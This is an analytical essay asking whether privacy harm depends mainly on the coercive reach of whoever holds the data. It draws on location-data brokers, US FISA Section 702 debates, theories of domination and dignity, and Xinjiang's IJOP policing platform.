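# Privacy harm and the coercive reach of whoever holds the data

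## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Privacy harm is the damage people suffer when someone collects, keeps, shares or uses information about them. The claim is that the danger depends mainly on who has the information, and in particular on whether that party can use force where the person lives. Much public argument about surveillance starts instead from how many people a database covers and how much it records about each.

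Suppose the police in a woman's city and a spy service on another continent hold identical copies of a file on her. The file records where her phone has been for three years, which shows where she sleeps and works, and which clinics and political meetings she has visited. The police could be at her door within the hour, but the spy service could do very little to her physically unless she travels or it is willing to run a risky operation abroad.

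Files like this are on sale. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes a product that offers location records drawn from consumer apps and digital advertising. A 2021 sales document says the records cover up to 500 million phones and other devices, but the researchers could not establish today's coverage. The buyers they found include police in Los Angeles and Tucson, the US immigration agency ICE, El Salvador's national police, Hungarian domestic intelligence and the US Navy's intelligence office. In principle, a Hungarian officer a few streets away and a US naval analyst across an ocean could both see location records from the same phone in Budapest.

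The records carry an advertising identifier, a code that marks the device, instead of a name, but this does little to hide who uses the phone. The sales document for El Salvador explains how an analyst gets from the code to a person. A map of where the phone spends its days and nights gives the workplace and the home, and the names of Wi-Fi networks can give a surname. The document also suggests sending "ground forces" to the places a suspect visits, which only a data holder with people nearby can easily do.

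A *data holder* is any state, company, group or person that has data about someone and can use it, and the *data subject* is the person the data is about. *Identification* means singling out a particular person from data, including by linking an anonymous account to a name. *Data volume* covers both how many people a dataset includes and how much it records about each. It often grows through *bulk collection*, which means gathering data on many people without selecting each one as a target.

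*Coercive reach* is the holder's ability to use force against or detain a given person where that person is. It depends on both the holder and the person, so the same agency can have a great deal of it over a student in Budapest and hardly any once she moves to Toronto. Some reach remains after such a move because governments also practise *transnational repression*, using threats, violence or pressure against critics who live in other countries. One common method is *coercion by proxy*, in which they punish or threaten relatives at home to control someone abroad. A state may also have *reach over the holder*, the power to make a company or agency hand over its data. It can have this power without having reach over the data subject, and vice versa.

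### The types of privacy harm

The usual catalogue of harms comes from *Privacy Harms*, by the American law professors Citron and Solove (2022). They wanted to help US courts, which often throw out privacy cases because the judges see no injury they recognise. They distinguish seven types of harm. Physical harm is bodily injury or death. One of their examples is the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, whose murderer got her home address from California's motor vehicle records with a private investigator's help. Economic harm is a loss of money or of something's value, and reputational harm is damage to a person's standing in the community. Psychological harm ranges from anguish to the disturbance of someone's peace.

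Autonomy harm restricts or unduly influences people's choices. It includes the *chilling effect*, in which people hold back from lawful speech, reading or association because they fear being watched. Discrimination harm entrenches inequality by disadvantaging people because of their race, gender or membership of another group. Relationship harm is the loss of confidentiality, and later of trust, between people who depend on each other.

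Only physical harm is violence, so on a simple count, six of the seven types of privacy harm in Citron and Solove's typology need no force. This looks bad for the claim, but the count doesn't measure how much each type matters, and the typology fits state coercion awkwardly. Arrest has no type of its own. A week in a cell without injury is not "bodily injury or death", so it has to go under coercion, a subtype of autonomy harm. Coercive reach covers both detention and injury, and therefore cuts across two of the seven types. Citron and Solove's examples of coercion are quite mild: a law that stops clinics from making treatment conditional on handing over data for marketing, and another that limits charging people more for using their privacy rights. They add that they could not find many cases, which is roughly what one would expect from a typology built for civil lawsuits, where the defendant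 is usually a business.

Ordinary people mostly describe privacy harms that don't involve force. Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Legal Lens*, collected 369 privacy incidents from 151 Americans in January 2025. Most of the harm they described was fear and a lost sense of safety. Institutions were the main actors in about half of the incidents, and all but one of those cases involved corporations, so the state hardly appears. The sample explains much of this. It came from a paid survey platform in a single country, and the researchers note that they ran the survey before political changes that may have raised concern about the government.

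Some of the fear also comes from the data holder's ability to reach the victim. One participant had been stalked 25 years earlier and believed it was over, until the stalker used Facebook to find the victim's grown children and got the victim's location from them. The survey classifies the resulting harm as psychological, but the victim was afraid because the man could now turn up at the house.

### A weak claim and a strong one

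The weak version of the claim is that coercive reach matters a great deal. If two holders have the same data and the same intentions, the one that can detain the data subject is more dangerous. Hardly anyone would deny this. The strong version, which could well be false, is that reach matters more than data volume, so that to judge how much danger a person is in, one should ask who can coerce them before asking how much data is on file.

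A popular form of the argument appeared in Reason (2018), a libertarian magazine, where a columnist dismissed complaints about Facebook's carelessness with data: "Facebook and Google cannot use force. Government can." This is a fair description of the two companies, but using it to judge risk assumes that the data stay with them.

Personal data often do not stay with whoever first collected them. Sherman (2025), in *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker*, recounts that Russian hackers announced in January 2025 that they had broken into Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, which confirmed the hack within days. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Claim Massive Breach of Location Data Giant, Threaten to Leak Data*, the customers for such data often include the US military, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. A record collected by a phone app can therefore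 end up with an agency that makes arrests, with thieves, or with both. Citron and Solove make the general point with a hypothetical in which Company A improperly passes data to Company B, and the harm depends on what Company B does with them.

The magazine's contrast is also weak because governments are not the only ones who use force. In *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026) coded 257 privacy incidents from 2024 news reports in the United States, Britain and Australia by the attacker's resources and whether the attacker had picked out a victim. Physical harm, such as violence by a partner, was associated with attackers who had a particular target and no more than an ordinary person's resources. Mass surveillance generally took the resources of a government or a sizeable company and singled nobody out.

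This partly supports the strong claim, because a violent ex-husband with a street address can do more physical harm than someone holding millions of records in a distant data center. But it also means that reach depends on being close and willing to do harm, and many private people are both. Veitch and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates. Their sample also excludes data breaches and covers only three democracies, so it largely misses police in authoritarian states and data theft by foreign intelligence services, which are the cases that would help most in deciding whether the claim is true.

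### A formula for expected harm

Multiplying factors is a standard way to assess risk. According to *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), government agencies have begun to treat privacy risk as the likelihood of a harm times its impact, and the US standards body NIST now also frames privacy in terms of risk. Under the method in *Privacy Risk Assessment* (2017), a likelihood is meaningful only for a stated adversary with particular aims, capabilities and prior knowledge. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015), a survey of ways to measure privacy, warns that measures computed purely from properties of the data implicitly assume that the adversary has limited capabilities. Anyone who judges danger by the size of a database makes a similar assumption about the holder.

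The formula below splits likelihood into parts so that reach has its own symbol. It is notation made for this argument and is not established in the literature. Nobody has measured its terms.

Expected harm = Σ P × (I × M × R × S + N)

The sum runs over every holder who may come to have the data. For each of them:

- P is the chance that this holder gets the data.
- I is the chance that the holder then identifies the person.
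- M is the chance that, having identified the person, the holder has a motive to act.
- R is the chance that a holder with a motive can reach the person with force or detention.
- S is how severe that force would be.
- N is the expected harm that needs no force, such as fraud, shame or fear.

Filling this in for each plausible data holder gives a crude *threat model*, a structured account of who might cause harm, by what means, how likely the harm is and what would prevent it.

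Motive is the hardest of these to put a number on. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) gives the example of a hospital worker who has access to patient records and no interest in misusing them. Then a celebrity checks in, and the worker has a reason to look. M rises from about zero to something significant, even though the worker's access hasn't changed.

The example of the woman with the two files uses invented numbers. It assumes that both holders certainly have the data (P = 1) and that force from either would be equally severe.

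| Holder | I | M | R | I × M × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local police | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |
| Foreign spy service | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000009 |

The police are 500 times as dangerous to her as the spies are. The spies are 1.8 times as likely to work out who she is, but the police have 900 times the reach, and 900 divided by 1.8 is 500. Even if more data made the spies certain to identify her, the police would still be 450 times as dangerous.

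Two things shrink this 500-to-1 ratio. The first is N, the harm a holder causes without force. If detention has a severity of 1,000 on some scale and each holder also causes 5 units of harm without force, the police account for 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 units and the spies for 0.009 + 5, a little over 5. The ratio falls to less than 2 to 1. So the strong claim needs the harms without force to be fairly small, or it must be limited to violence and detention.

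The other is the number of people on file, since the table gives the risk to only one person. If the police hold files on a city of a million people, the invented odds imply that 4,500 of them will be harmed by force. If the spy service holds files on 500 million people, its much smaller odds give the same total. A person judging their own danger and a legislator judging the total harm a database will do can therefore rank the same two holders differently without either making a mistake. Citron and Solove describe something similar on the civil side, where an organisation does each person a very small harm and the total across millions is large.

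In the reverse case, a writer living in the capital of a repressive state publishes attacks on its ruler under a false name. The police are keen to find the author (M = 0.8) and could easily make the arrest (R = 0.9), but they have no idea who it is (I = 0.0001), so the product is 0.000072. Then a website hands over the phone number behind the account, and I rises to 0.95. The product is now 0.684, which is 9,500 times higher, and the whole increase comes from the new data because M and R have not changed.

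The writer's case shows that data can be decisive, but it involved only a single phone number, so it leaves open whether having more data usually is. Volume is not a term in the formula, but it affects the terms that are. A broader dataset is more likely to include the person the holder wants to target. Citizen Lab observes that for tracking a chosen target, it does not matter if 90 percent of the records are wrong, as long as the data include the target's device. A dataset with more detail about each person helps with identification, may reveal something that gives the holder a motive, and offers more material for fraud or embarrassment.

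So which factor is the main one? None of them is, taken by itself. Halve any factor in a product and the product halves, whichever one it was, much as neither length nor width contributes more to the area of a single rectangle. The question gets an answer only when there is a set of cases to compare, and then the answer depends on which factor varies most from case to case. (In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and the factor to look for is the one whose logarithm is most spread out.)

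Reach differs 900-fold between the two holders of the woman's file, while identification differs less than twofold, so reach matters far more in that comparison. Among the residents of one city under one police force, reach is about the same for everybody, and nearly all the variation comes from whom the police can identify and whom they care about. The strong claim could therefore be right when comparing holders and wrong when comparing residents, so it can't be tested unless the person asserting it says which comparison they mean.

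### Three tests

I, M and R have no ready-made values in real cases, but some pairs of cases differ in one of them and roughly match in the other two.

One test keeps the data the same and varies the holder's reach. When a state obtains a dataset that covers people both inside and outside its territory, researchers can compare what happens to each group. If the strong claim is right, arrests and injuries should be concentrated among the people the state can reach and almost absent among those it can't.

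Comparisons between data holders can mislead because motive often differs along with reach, or instead of it. Open University's *Privacy Harms*, a teaching text, mentions that in some countries people face torture or execution if their sexual orientation becomes known. The police of a tolerant country could reach a gay resident just as easily, but they have no wish to, and the law would stop them. So although the same fact can be deadly under one holder and harmless under another, the difference here is in M and S, and the example tells us almost nothing about R.

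Another kind of comparison keeps the reach the same and changes the data, by looking at one police force before and after it obtains more information. If the strong claim is right, not much should change. The Tucson police supply a small counterexample. Citizen Lab cites an internal report in which they describe searching Webloc for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries. The identifiers kept ending up at the same apartment after each crime, and the search also turned up the bar where the suspect worked. The police already had the power to make an arrest but had not identified a suspect. However, the report was part of a request for the State of Arizona to reimburse the cost of the software, and such requests tend to emphasize successes. More generally, police tend to seek data when they have already decided to crack down, so extra arrests may owe as much to stronger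 motive as to better identification. The best comparisons therefore use a change in the data whose date the police did not choose.

In the last kind, *reach changes while the data stay the same*, because a company changes hands, a government falls and its successor inherits the files, or the data subject crosses a border. TikTok seemed to offer a test in January 2026, when its American business passed to a majority-US-owned joint venture in which its Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9 percent. EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app’s US takeover* reports that removals of the app rose by nearly 150 percent in five days, and that many users blamed a line in the privacy policy about collecting "citizenship or immigration status". The wording was not new, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *TikTok users panic over the app’s ‘immigration data’ collection*. One possible explanation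 is that people tolerated the sentence while the owner was in Beijing and became alarmed when the owner came within easy reach of their own immigration authorities.

However, the data TikTok may collect changed on the same day as its owner. Lin (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, compared the old and new policies and found that TikTok may now collect precise location from users who switch on location services, whereas the 2024 policy said that current versions of the app did not collect GPS data from Americans. Deleting the app also suggests alarm but doesn't show that anyone was harmed. EMARKETER adds that TikTok did not lose a major share of its US users in the surge of deletions.

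All of these comparisons depend on harms that somebody has noticed, and arrests are much easier to notice than the results of espionage. When the police take someone away, the family knows, a lawyer may file papers, and sometimes a newspaper reports it. When a foreign service uses stolen records to unmask an informant or pressure an official, both governments usually have reasons to keep quiet, and the victim may never learn how they were exposed. A tally of known harms will therefore favour the strong claim even if foreign services do a lot of damage. Veitch and colleagues had a related problem with mass surveillance. They call its effects hard to observe because they often consist of things people did not do, so they counted mass surveillance as a harm in itself. That is defensible, but it means their data cannot show how much harm the surveillance does.

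There is also a less noticed bias in the other direction, because an arrest may be public while the role of data in it stays hidden. Nearly 20 sheriff's offices in Texas have had a login for Tangles, the investigation platform to which Webloc is an add-on. Citizen Lab reports that when the *Texas Observer* asked 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration attorneys about Tangles, nobody could give an example of it being mentioned in court records. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said that either the software is a massive waste of public money or the police are hiding its use from judges and defendants. If they are hiding it, anyone who studies those arrests will see officers with the power to detain people and attribute the harm to their coercive reach, without learning that the officers used purchased location data to decide whom to look for.

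## Is surveillance worse when the watcher can arrest you?

In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden began disclosing US National Security Agency surveillance, an official oversight board asked Posner, a Chicago law professor, whether foreigners should get the same basic protection from American surveillance as Americans. In *Statement to the Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, Posner (2014) argued that they should not, partly because the US government has coercive power over Americans but "almost never" has it over foreigners. In his view, the government could therefore misuse private information to harm Americans but not foreigners, who have governments of their own to protect them.

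His other reasons mostly concern the national interest. For example, if the United States unilaterally stopped spying on other countries' citizens, those countries would gain nothing by spying less on Americans. Only the argument from coercive power is about what happens to the person under surveillance.

Posner also tells a story to answer people who think spying on foreigners violates their dignity. An NSA keyword search wrongly flags a foreigner's email to a lover, therapist or doctor. An analyst reads the email, sees that it has nothing to do with terrorism or any other threat, and deletes it. The writer never finds out, and the analyst doesn't know who the writer is. Posner finds it hard to see an affront to dignity in this, "or even a harm", and compares it to a police officer overhearing a bit of private conversation on a bus.

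The story is persuasive, but it doesn't support the argument about coercive power. The officer on the bus can arrest the passengers, but they come to no harm because the officer has no interest in what they said and keeps no record of it. The same is true of the analyst and the email. If the writer lived in Ohio and nothing else changed, the email would be just as harmless. The analyst's coercive reach would matter only if the analyst kept the email, learned who wrote it and wanted to use it. It would then make a great difference whether the writer lived in Ohio or Oman.

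The remark about foreigners' own governments is also weak. The German government can protect its citizens from American agents and is usually willing to, but someone in Yemen may not have such a government. Many people have more to fear from their own government than from the American one, and their distance from the United States doesn't protect them if the NSA passes its information to that government.

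### Self-government and the need for wiretaps

Three months before Posner's statement, five advisers appointed by President Obama also defended stricter rules for spying on Americans, but for a different reason. In their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013) point to the decades before 1978, when the government spied on citizens to manipulate domestic politics. A government that can watch its opponents may be able to stop them from replacing it. They argue that every nation therefore has good reason to put special limits on surveillance of the people who take part in its self-government.

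Unlike Posner, whose argument depends on whom the police can arrest, they base theirs on who belongs to the political community. They also disagree with him about dignity, which they think people have "wherever people may reside". They wanted the government to protect foreigners better than it did, for instance by never targeting a foreigner abroad solely for political views or religious convictions, and never spying to steal trade secrets. Even with those reforms, an American abroad would keep three advantages over a foreigner abroad: a higher standard of suspicion, a judge's order for each target, and stricter rules on deleting and sharing what the agencies collect.

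One of the five, Peter Swire, returned to the subject with two co-authors in *The Important, Justifiable, and Constrained Role of Nationality in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Swire, Woo and Desai, 2019). They observe that a government at home "can use coercive force", but draw a different conclusion from this than Posner does. At home, the police can question witnesses, and a judge can issue a warrant to open a locked door or jail a witness who refuses to cooperate. A state with these tools can manage with fewer wiretaps. Abroad it has none of them, and interception may be the only way to learn anything. Because this argument is about the need for surveillance, it would hold even if officials never misused the records.

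Swire and colleagues later argue that surveillance endangers the political opposition and the press. The Watergate burglars targeted the opposition party's headquarters. In the same period, the FBI and CIA illegally opened mail and tapped phones to spy on the civil rights and antiwar movements. Swire and colleagues find the same pattern today in Russia, Venezuela and Turkey, where a court sentenced an opposition member of parliament to 25 years in prison in 2017. In such cases, surveillance is dangerous largely because the state can lock up the people it watches, so coercive reach matters to this argument as well.

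However, much of the harm they have in mind falls on people whose data the government may not hold. When a government jails or frightens opposition leaders, every voter loses a choice, and the formula for expected harm omits this loss because it counts only what happens to the data subject. The argument also addresses only the threat each government poses to its own nation. NSA surveillance of a German politician could harm German democracy even if it leaves American democracy no worse off.

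### Where US law draws the line

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get a special court's order before wiretapping anyone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The law did not cover surveillance abroad. By the early 2000s a large share of the world's communications ran through the United States, so the agencies needed a court order to collect, on American soil, even messages between two foreigners. Congress removed that requirement in 2008 with Section 702.

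Under Section 702, the court approves categories of targets once a year, such as international terrorists, and the NSA picks the individuals. The agency must reasonably believe that each target is outside the United States, is not a US person (a citizen or permanent resident, wherever they are), and is using a particular email address or phone number to communicate foreign intelligence. American companies then have to hand over the messages. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the official estimate for 2025 was 349,823 targets.

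Clarke and colleagues illustrate the rules with someone in Chicago who emails a foreign friend abroad. The government is much more likely to collect that email than one sent to an American in Paris or a foreigner in New York. The table lists those people with the two reasons for protecting them.

| Target | Can US police make the arrest? | US citizen? | Rule under FISA as of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
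| American in Chicago | Yes | Yes | Court order, probable cause |
| American in Paris | With French help, or when the American comes home | Yes | Court order, probable cause |
| Foreigner in New York | Yes | No | Court order, probable cause |
| Foreigner in Berlin | With German help | No | No individual order |

Posner's argument explains why the law protected the foreigner in New York, whom the FBI could arrest even though he couldn't vote. The argument from self-government explains why it protected the American in Paris, who could vote in US elections but was mostly out of reach. In effect, the law protected anyone to whom either reason applied, which left out the foreigner in Berlin.

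The watcher's coercive reach matters less under the US Constitution. In 1986 Mexican police delivered a Mexican citizen, René Verdugo-Urquidez, to US marshals at the border. While he was in a California jail, American agents working with Mexican officials searched his houses in Mexico without a US warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, did not apply, even though he was in American custody. As Clarke and colleagues explain, the Court held that the amendment protects "the people", meaning members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country.

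Section 702 surveillance also reaches Americans. When a foreign target writes to an American, the NSA collects the American's replies too, and the FBI can search the stored messages for Americans without a warrant. By Posner's reasoning, this should be the most worrying use of the database, because the FBI can arrest the people it looks up. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Surveillance of foreign targets can also lead to welcome arrests. The NSA credits Section 702 with a critical part in uncovering a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, a discovery that led to the conviction of Najibullah Zazi, who was living in Colorado.

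Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Congress had appeared to be moving towards a three-year extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator who had used his post to attack the president's perceived foes, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) reported that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law because they feared he would use its data as a weapon. The likely motive of the person in charge had changed, though the database was no larger than a week earlier and the government had no more power to arrest people. That change mattered because Americans were within his government's reach.

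The repeal took effect on June 12, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court authorisations already in force run until they expire. The current one expires on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government would generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each target. The foreigner in Berlin would then get much the same protection as the American in Chicago, at least when the government collects the messages inside the United States. The American in Paris might lose some protection, because the repeal also removed the sections that required court orders for Americans abroad.

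This may never happen. Two senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported that in November supporters in Congress planned to revive the law through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress and 26 others signed a letter opposing the plan, which the group announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Critics most want a warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages, which would not help foreigners.

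### One rule for everyone

Universalists think everyone should have the same privacy rights. Swire and colleagues quote two of them. Joseph Cannataci, as UN special rapporteur on privacy, said that online privacy should not depend on "the passport in your pocket". The international lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote that distinctions based on nationality alone "would seem hard to justify".

Both men object to distinctions based on nationality, which is only a rough guide to coercive power. A universalist could disregard nationality and still hold that a state owes extra protection to everyone its police can arrest. European human rights law has room for this view. Courts there first ask whether someone has a right to privacy, which everyone does, and then whether the state can justify interfering with it. A state's power to act on what it learns could count at the second step, as part of how serious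 the interference is.

Swire and colleagues object on practical grounds to a single surveillance rule for citizens and foreigners. They expect that in a war or a foreign crisis, the lax standard for spying on enemies would become the rule for everyone, including a country's own opposition and press. The fear is reasonable, but there has since been some evidence against it from Germany, which their paper cites as another country that protects its own people more than foreigners. In May 2020, the German Constitutional Court ruled that the right to private telecommunications binds the country's foreign intelligence service even when it monitors foreigners abroad. The court still allowed such monitoring with safeguards, and Germans kept the protection they had.

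Asaf Lubin, another international lawyer, criticised the universalists in a 2018 article on the "myth" of a universal right to privacy. States everywhere spy on foreigners under looser rules than they apply at home. Lubin thinks human rights lawyers should accept that some differences are legitimate and attack the ones that are not.

The strongest legal support for the universalists came from the European Court of Human Rights' *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). The applicants, an American in Florida and an Italian in Berlin, believed that Britain had intercepted their communications in bulk, but a British tribunal refused to investigate because they lived outside the country. The Strasbourg court disagreed, ruling that the interference occurs where the messages "are intercepted, searched, examined and used", as quoted in Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot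 digitally spy on people outside its borders*. Britain was therefore answerable because this happened on its territory. British law would likewise apply to a search of a London flat even if the tenant was in Florida at the time.

Posner had read similar wording in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in nearly the opposite way. The covenant protects people within a state's territory and "subject to its jurisdiction", which he took to mean that American officials must have control of the person, for example in a facility they run. Surveillance rarely involves such control. For the Strasbourg court, it was enough that the state handled the messages on its own soil.

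The ruling decides which state is answerable but shows little about how much the two men suffered. The court awarded them €33,155 in costs and no damages, according to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom’s bulk interception* (2023), and they agreed that the finding of a violation was sufficient satisfaction.

### Domination and dignity

The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about what is wrong with surveillance. One answer comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom means not being dominated. Roughly, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it does. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but everything she does still depends on his staying kind.

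A woman's local police and a distant spy service might both hold a file on her. The police may have almost no motive to hurt her, so her expected harm is small. On Pettit's view, that is little comfort if nobody can hold the police to account, because she is safe only as long as they remain uninterested in her. Their coercive reach therefore matters a great deal on this view, and more than their motive does.

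But checks on power matter as much as the power itself, which is a problem for Posner. An American can vote, sue, complain to a member of Congress and insist on a warrant, while a foreigner in Berlin can do hardly any of this to the US government. The government has much less power over Germans than over Americans, but it also faces fewer checks on how it uses that power. Under Pettit's theory, we can't tell which group is worse off without looking at how well the checks work, and the quarrel over Pulte suggests that confidence in them is limited even in Congress.

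It is also unclear how much has to happen before surveillance counts as interference. The historian Quentin Skinner, who shares Pettit's idea of freedom, said after the Snowden disclosures that people lose liberty when someone has the power to read their email, even if no one reads it. If he is right, the NSA can dominate a person it could never arrest. If interference has to change what people are able to do, whoever holds the data needs some means of pressure. Police are the obvious one, but knowing a secret that could end a marriage might also be enough.

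On the other main account, surveillance is wrong because it is an affront to dignity, regardless of the watcher's reach. The legal scholar Edward Bloustein defended this view in 1964, and the philosopher Stanley Benn gave a version in 1971 that applies to Posner's analyst. According to Benn, secret observation wrongs people because it deceives them about the situation in which they are acting. The woman writing to her therapist thinks that only the therapist will read the email. She stays deceived because she never finds out about the analyst, yet Posner offers her not finding out as a reason to think nothing bad has happened. The passengers on the bus are not deceived, because they know that strangers can hear them.

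If Benn is right, an analyst who reads someone's email commits the same kind of wrong whether the writer lives in Ohio or Oman. Similarly, a landlord who secretly reads a tenant's diary and puts it back wrongs her even if she is never in any danger. This dignity account is compatible with the claim that danger depends mainly on the coercive reach of whoever holds the data. But it undercuts Posner's use of that claim, which depends on the further premise that privacy rights exist only to prevent harm from misuse. Clarke and colleagues reject that premise, so they wanted limits on spying even on people the US government was unlikely to hurt.

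### Is "almost never" true?

A few weeks after Posner's statement, Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in a public debate, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata is the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Hayden quickly added that the government did not do this with Americans' phone records, which were the subject of the debate. So by his account, the government used metadata to kill people abroad, the group that Posner thought it could not harm.

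The Director of National Intelligence reported in 2016 that US strikes outside the main war zones had killed between 2,436 and 2,697 people from 2009 to 2015, or about 370 a year. For some seven billion foreigners, the average risk was about one in 19 million a year, so "almost never" is a fair description. But Section 702 had only 89,138 targets in 2013. If everyone killed in the strikes had been on that list, a target's risk would have been about one in 240 a year. The real figure must have been different, because many of the dead were surely not Section 702 targets and the count leaves out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Still, a foreigner whom the agencies had singled out could be in far more danger than one whose email they happened to collect.

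Posner could reply that he meant misuse, and that killing a terrorist leader is what the data is for. US officials have said that Section 702 contributed to the 2022 strike on Ayman al-Zawahiri, the head of al-Qaeda, and few people would call that misuse. But the government's own count of deaths from strikes between 2009 and 2015 includes 64 to 116 non-combatants, and independent counts are several times higher. An American suspected of a crime at home would normally be tried before the state could kill him.

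The United States can also reach people abroad through extradition. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Chinese executive of the technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. She spent almost three years on bail in Canada before prosecutors made a deal with her. She would have been safe in Shenzhen, since China does not extradite its own citizens, and many other countries have the same rule. Posner's point about the protection of one's own government is therefore right for many people until they travel. It is much weaker where governments extradite their own citizens, as Britain sometimes does.

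The US Treasury can impose sanctions on foreigners who stay in their own countries. It can freeze their assets without a trial, partly on the basis of secret intelligence, and banks in other countries often close their accounts as well. Sanctions are coercive in the ordinary sense, but they fall outside coercive reach as defined here because they involve no force or detention.

Congress wrote an even milder power into Section 702 itself when it let agencies search the collected messages to vet foreigners who wanted to visit the United States. The US government may have no power over a student in Oman until she applies for a visa, but then an old email could be enough to keep her out.

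## What does more data do for police who can already make arrests?

The best-known theory of selective violence predicts that giving a city's police more data will change a lot, even though they can already arrest the people they watch. If coercive reach is what makes surveillance dangerous, the extra data shouldn't change much, because the police already have that reach.

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas asks why armed groups kill many civilians in one village and hardly any in the next. He distinguishes selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have supposedly done, from indiscriminate violence, which hits everyone in a place or group. Selective violence requires both control, because soldiers must be able to enter the village and find the person, and information about who is helping the enemy. Most of this information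 comes from neighbours, who will inform only if they expect protection from revenge.

Kalyvas therefore expected an army to do most of its selective killing where it is dominant but the other side still has some presence. Where the two sides are equally strong, the army doesn't know whom to kill because people are too afraid to inform. It finds few defectors to punish where it has complete control, since people there comply. Killings in the Argolid region of Greece in 1943 and 1944 mostly fitted this pattern.

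Police who have a database depend less on what neighbours tell them. If the theory carries over from villages at war, a state that learns more about people it already controls should at first arrest more of its opponents, because it can find them. Arrests should then fall as people stop resisting.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the government detained perhaps a million of them in what it called political education camps. Officials chose whom to detain partly by using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data on everyone in the region. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers use with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the findings.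 The investigators had no login, so they could study the app's forms and code but had to infer much about the central system.

Machines collect much of the data. Checkpoints read ID cards and faces, and some also secretly collect the identifying codes of people's phones. Drivers have to swipe an ID card to buy petrol. The platform also draws on electricity records and on the movements of phones and cars. Officials collect the rest in person, often on home visits that families apparently cannot refuse. The app prompts the officials for details such as height, blood type, bank account and the colour of the car. It all goes on file under the person's national ID number.

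The platform then looks for irregularities, mostly with simple if-then rules as far as Human Rights Watch could tell. An officer has to investigate if someone buys petrol for a car registered to another person, a phone goes silent, a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, someone stays abroad too long, or someone's relative has just got a new phone number. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

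The officer receives an alert, questions the person and fills in a form. For high electricity use, a menu lists explanations such as renovation or new appliances, along with "no explanation", which counts as suspicious. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further. When a checkpoint flags someone, the app can instruct officers to collect more information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

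In a leaked instruction, *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), officials ordered that suspects whom the local authorities could not yet clear be sent to "concentrated training", apparently with no role for the courts. They wanted a report within three days.

Another leaked document, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), gives the results for southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and put 706 in criminal detention, about two thirds of the total. They placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials wanted to lock up almost everyone the platform flagged, which is right if those 5,508 count as people they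 wanted to detain.

The same bulletin contains complaints about people who had moved away, phones registered under someone else's name and people still using the ID documents of the dead. Even police with complete control of the territory missed more than a fifth of the people on their list, at least partly because of bad records.

The platform clearly helped to fill the camps, but it is hard to say how many people would have escaped detention without it, because the police got better data and a stronger motive to detain people at about the same time. A new regional party secretary, Chen Quanguo, took over in August 2016 and ran a much harsher campaign than before.

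A leaked list from Aksu prefecture gives some idea of how much the data mattered. It names more than 2,000 detainees, usually with a sentence or two on why officials had detained them. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) explains how the group checked the list. For instance, Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 members of their immediate families, and when researchers rang a foreign number on the list, a detainee's sister answered.

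That detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, had received four calls from her sister's number in March 2017. The list gives their length to the second, so officials must have had her phone records. But many other entries needed little or no data. One man was listed for not paying rent on his land, another for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s, and some people because officials distrusted anyone born after 1980. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the detainees and did not accuse any of them of violence. Most of that tenth were on the list because of something a relative had done.

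An official who had worked with the platform explained that every locality had an arrest quota. Officers began with people they linked to riots or terrorist videos, but later, to meet the quota, they "began to arrest people randomly", including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours. Under a quota, the number of people detained depends on orders from above and space in the camps, and the data affect only who is detained.

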